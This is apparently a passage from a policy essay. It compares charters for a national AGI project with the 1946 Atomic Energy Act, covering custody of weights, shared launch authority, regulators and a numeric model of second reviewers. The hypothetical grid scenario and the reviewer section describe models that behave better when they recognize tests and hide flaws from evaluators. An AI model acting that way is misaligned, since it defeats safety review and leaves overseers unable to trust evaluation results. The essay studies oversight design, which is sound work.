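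Custody needs stricter rules than it had in 1946, when the President could order the Commission to deliver bombs whether or not the commissioners agreed. An AGI law could let the armed forces use a model on the custodian's computers without giving them a copy. The custodian could then see how they used it and cut off their access, which Anthropic could not do after the Defense Department installed Claude. Commanders would reasonably object that a ship can lose its connection during a war.

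Coded locks called Permissive Action Links eased a similar conflict over the bombs in Europe, and Hatz mentions a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI." A lock inside the model might not work because, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes, people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it further on dangerous data. A lock on the computer chips might last longer, but someone would still have to stop the holder from moving the weights to other chips.

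The 1946 Act did not specify who had authority to use the bomb, and Gibbons shows why an AGI law should not repeat this omission. She compares the heads of AI companies with the President, who alone can order a nuclear strike. A released model causes harm more slowly, through people who later misuse it, but in both cases one person makes a decision that could affect millions. Some other nuclear-armed countries involve more than one person in the decision to launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on a President's power to strike first. Moving AGI to the Defense Department would transfer this authority from executives to a Secretary or President without dividing it. Congress could divide it by requiring two officials to consent to the most dangerous uses. The law should count internal work as a use, since asking a model to design its successor could matter more than most military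 missions.

A safety reviewer needs a standard to apply. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown would occur less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for an advanced AI model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes broad hazard levels, modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Models at higher levels would need stronger safeguards.

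Congress has begun to consider letting the government block dangerous AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, one still a discussion draft, that would do this and create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before release. A license that covered only release would not address the dangers of training and internal use. Hatz found that several researchers who studied nuclear and aviation regulation wanted one outside body with deep technical expertise. Some wanted it to monitor development and testing as well as deployment.

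An AGI law could use the 1946 phrase "fully and currently informed" for its duty to inform, and define it in more detail. Hastings-Woodhouse would have technical staff report on a regular schedule, at each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous capability. These reports would begin well before the point at which work must stop. For emergencies, she suggests adapting CRITIC, a government system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

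A developer can still leave things out of a report. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would therefore place federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and facilities. The Defense Department already stations its own staff in weapons contractors' factories. Employees who disagree with their managers also need a way to raise their objections. Nuclear Regulatory Commission employees can take a technical dispute to a three-person panel, ideally from outside their own chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse would let a representative speak for dissenting employees so that they could stay anonymous.

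Hatz cites work by the philosopher Toby Ord that suggests secrecy would not give a project time to deal with safety later, though managers might argue that it would. Soviet spies obtained secrets from Los Alamos despite its security, and Ord expects key ideas to leak from an AI project with similar protection. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work at the end.

Under the 1946 Act, the armed forces could appeal to the President, but the safety staff could not. An AGI law could give a safety reviewer the same right. It could also require a President who overrides a refusal to give Congress written reasons. Reviewers would need protection from dismissal, and a clause like the one protecting the atomic commissioners might not be enough. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several commissions who had similar protection while their lawsuits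 continued.

The 1946 Act's treaty clause also deserves copying. Any part of the Act that conflicted with a later treaty, or with an international agreement that Congress had approved, would lose its force. A similar clause would let the United States join an agreement limiting AI without first rewriting its AGI law.

### A failed safety case under three charters

Suppose the safety team of a national AGI project must show that a new model is safe to use on the networks that run the electricity grid. The safety case fails because the model behaved better when it seemed to recognize a test, so the team cannot rule out that it would behave badly in real use. A foreign power is attacking the grid, and military commanders want the model within two weeks to help defend it.

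The table shows what would happen under three possible charters. It assumes that the separate regulator can refuse permission for internal use, and that Congress has given the President an emergency power to override the regulator.

| | Defense Department alone | 1946-style civilian commission | Civilian developer with separate regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the failure | The project's managers, and the Secretary if they report it | The commissioners, the military liaison committee and a joint committee of Congress | The developer, the regulator's own inspectors and Congress |
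| Who can stop the delivery | The project's commander or a superior | The commissioners | The developer or the regulator |
| Who can override a refusal | The Secretary or the President | The President, on appeal or by ordering delivery | The President, by a written order that goes to Congress |

Under the Defense Department charter, the people who want the model and the people who doubt its safety both report to the Secretary. The Secretary could settle their dispute in an afternoon, and the President might hear only that the model was ready. This speed would be valuable during an attack, which the Secretary would know more about than an outside reviewer. But the Secretary would also have the strongest reason to accept a weak safety case.

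*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns of a "race to the bottom" in how national security agencies evaluate large general-purpose models, and argues that these models should meet the same risk thresholds as other defense systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military AI will have the same weaknesses as any other AI, so moving a model to a military network would not remove its flaws.

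A 1946-style commission would make the dispute harder to hide. If the commissioners refused to deliver the model, the liaison committee could appeal through the Secretary to the President, who could also order delivery without an appeal. The commanders might well get the model within two weeks, but the President would have made the decision personally, and some members of Congress would know about the failed safety case.

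This charter offers less protection if the commissioners themselves want to approve the model. They would be judging their own agency's work, and the safety staff, like the experts who advised the Commission about the Fermi reactor, could object but not appeal.

With a separate regulator, the commanders could not get the model simply by persuading its developer. The inspectors would have seen the test results themselves, and they could approve the model for some purposes and not others, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests. For example, the regulator might let the model study the attackers' software on isolated computers while people decided whether to act on its advice. That would help the defenders without connecting a doubtful model to the grid.

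The regulator could also be too cautious. It would not be responsible for defending the grid, and might spend the two weeks asking for more tests while people died in a blackout that the model could have prevented. This is the best reason for an emergency override. Congress could make the President's order expire after a few days unless the regulator agreed to extend it, though a copy of the weights could do lasting damage before then. An order that allowed the model to be used only on the developer's own computers would be safer.

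A determined President could obtain the model under any of these charters. Congress could deny the President an override under the separate-regulator charter, but a small group of technical experts could then withhold a system the commander in chief considered essential in an attack.

### Illustration: what a second reviewer adds

These numbers are invented to show how the calculation works, and nobody knows the real rates. Suppose developers build 1,000 models and 10 percent of them have a serious flaw. The developers' own safety teams catch 70 of the 100 flawed models and miss 30, or 3 percent of all the models. A second reviewer then looks for the flaws they missed.

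| Second reviewer | Share of missed flaws the reviewer catches | Flawed models that slip through |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30 of 1,000, or 3% |
| Reviewer who depends on the developer's reports | One in ten | 27 of 1,000, or 2.7% |
| Independent reviewer with full access | Half | 15 of 1,000, or 1.5% |

The general formula is:

Share that slips through = p × (1 − d) × (1 − r)

Here p is the share of models with a serious flaw, d is the share of those flaws the developer catches, and r is the share of the developer's misses that the reviewer catches. Over ten models, the chance of missing at least one flawed model is about 26 percent with no reviewer, 24 percent with the dependent reviewer and 14 percent with the informed one. The dependent reviewer reduces the risk very little, even though a law requiring either reviewer could be described as requiring outside review.

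Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. If an auditor sees only what the developer chooses to provide, the result may be closer to 2.7 percent than to 1.5 percent.

The calculation assumes that someone fixes or stops every flawed model that either team catches, and that the developer works just as hard when it expects a second review. If the developer relied on the reviewer and caught only 40 of the 100 flawed models, an informed reviewer who caught half of the remaining 60 would let 30 through, as many as with no reviewer. If the developer kept up its effort but officials overrode the informed reviewer in 3 of the 15 cases it caught, 18 flawed models would go into use.

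Shared blind spots could do more harm than any of these. A reviewer might catch half of all flaws alone, but if it used the same tests as the developer, it might find only flaws the developer had already caught. The share slipping through would then stay at 3 percent. In a milder case, 10 of the 30 missed models might have flaws that neither team can detect, perhaps because the models recognize tests and hide the behavior. If the reviewer caught 10 of the other 20, then 20 flawed models, or 2 percent, would still slip through. A reviewer therefore needs methods and people different from the developer's, as well as independence and access. Even then, both teams could miss a flaw that nobody yet knows how to look for.

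The formula leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly held up 5 percent of the 900 sound models, it would delay 45 of them to stop 15 flawed ones. Three needless delays for each flawed model stopped might be too many for a program that schedules repairs, but they would be a minor drawback if the flaw could let an AGI system escape human control.
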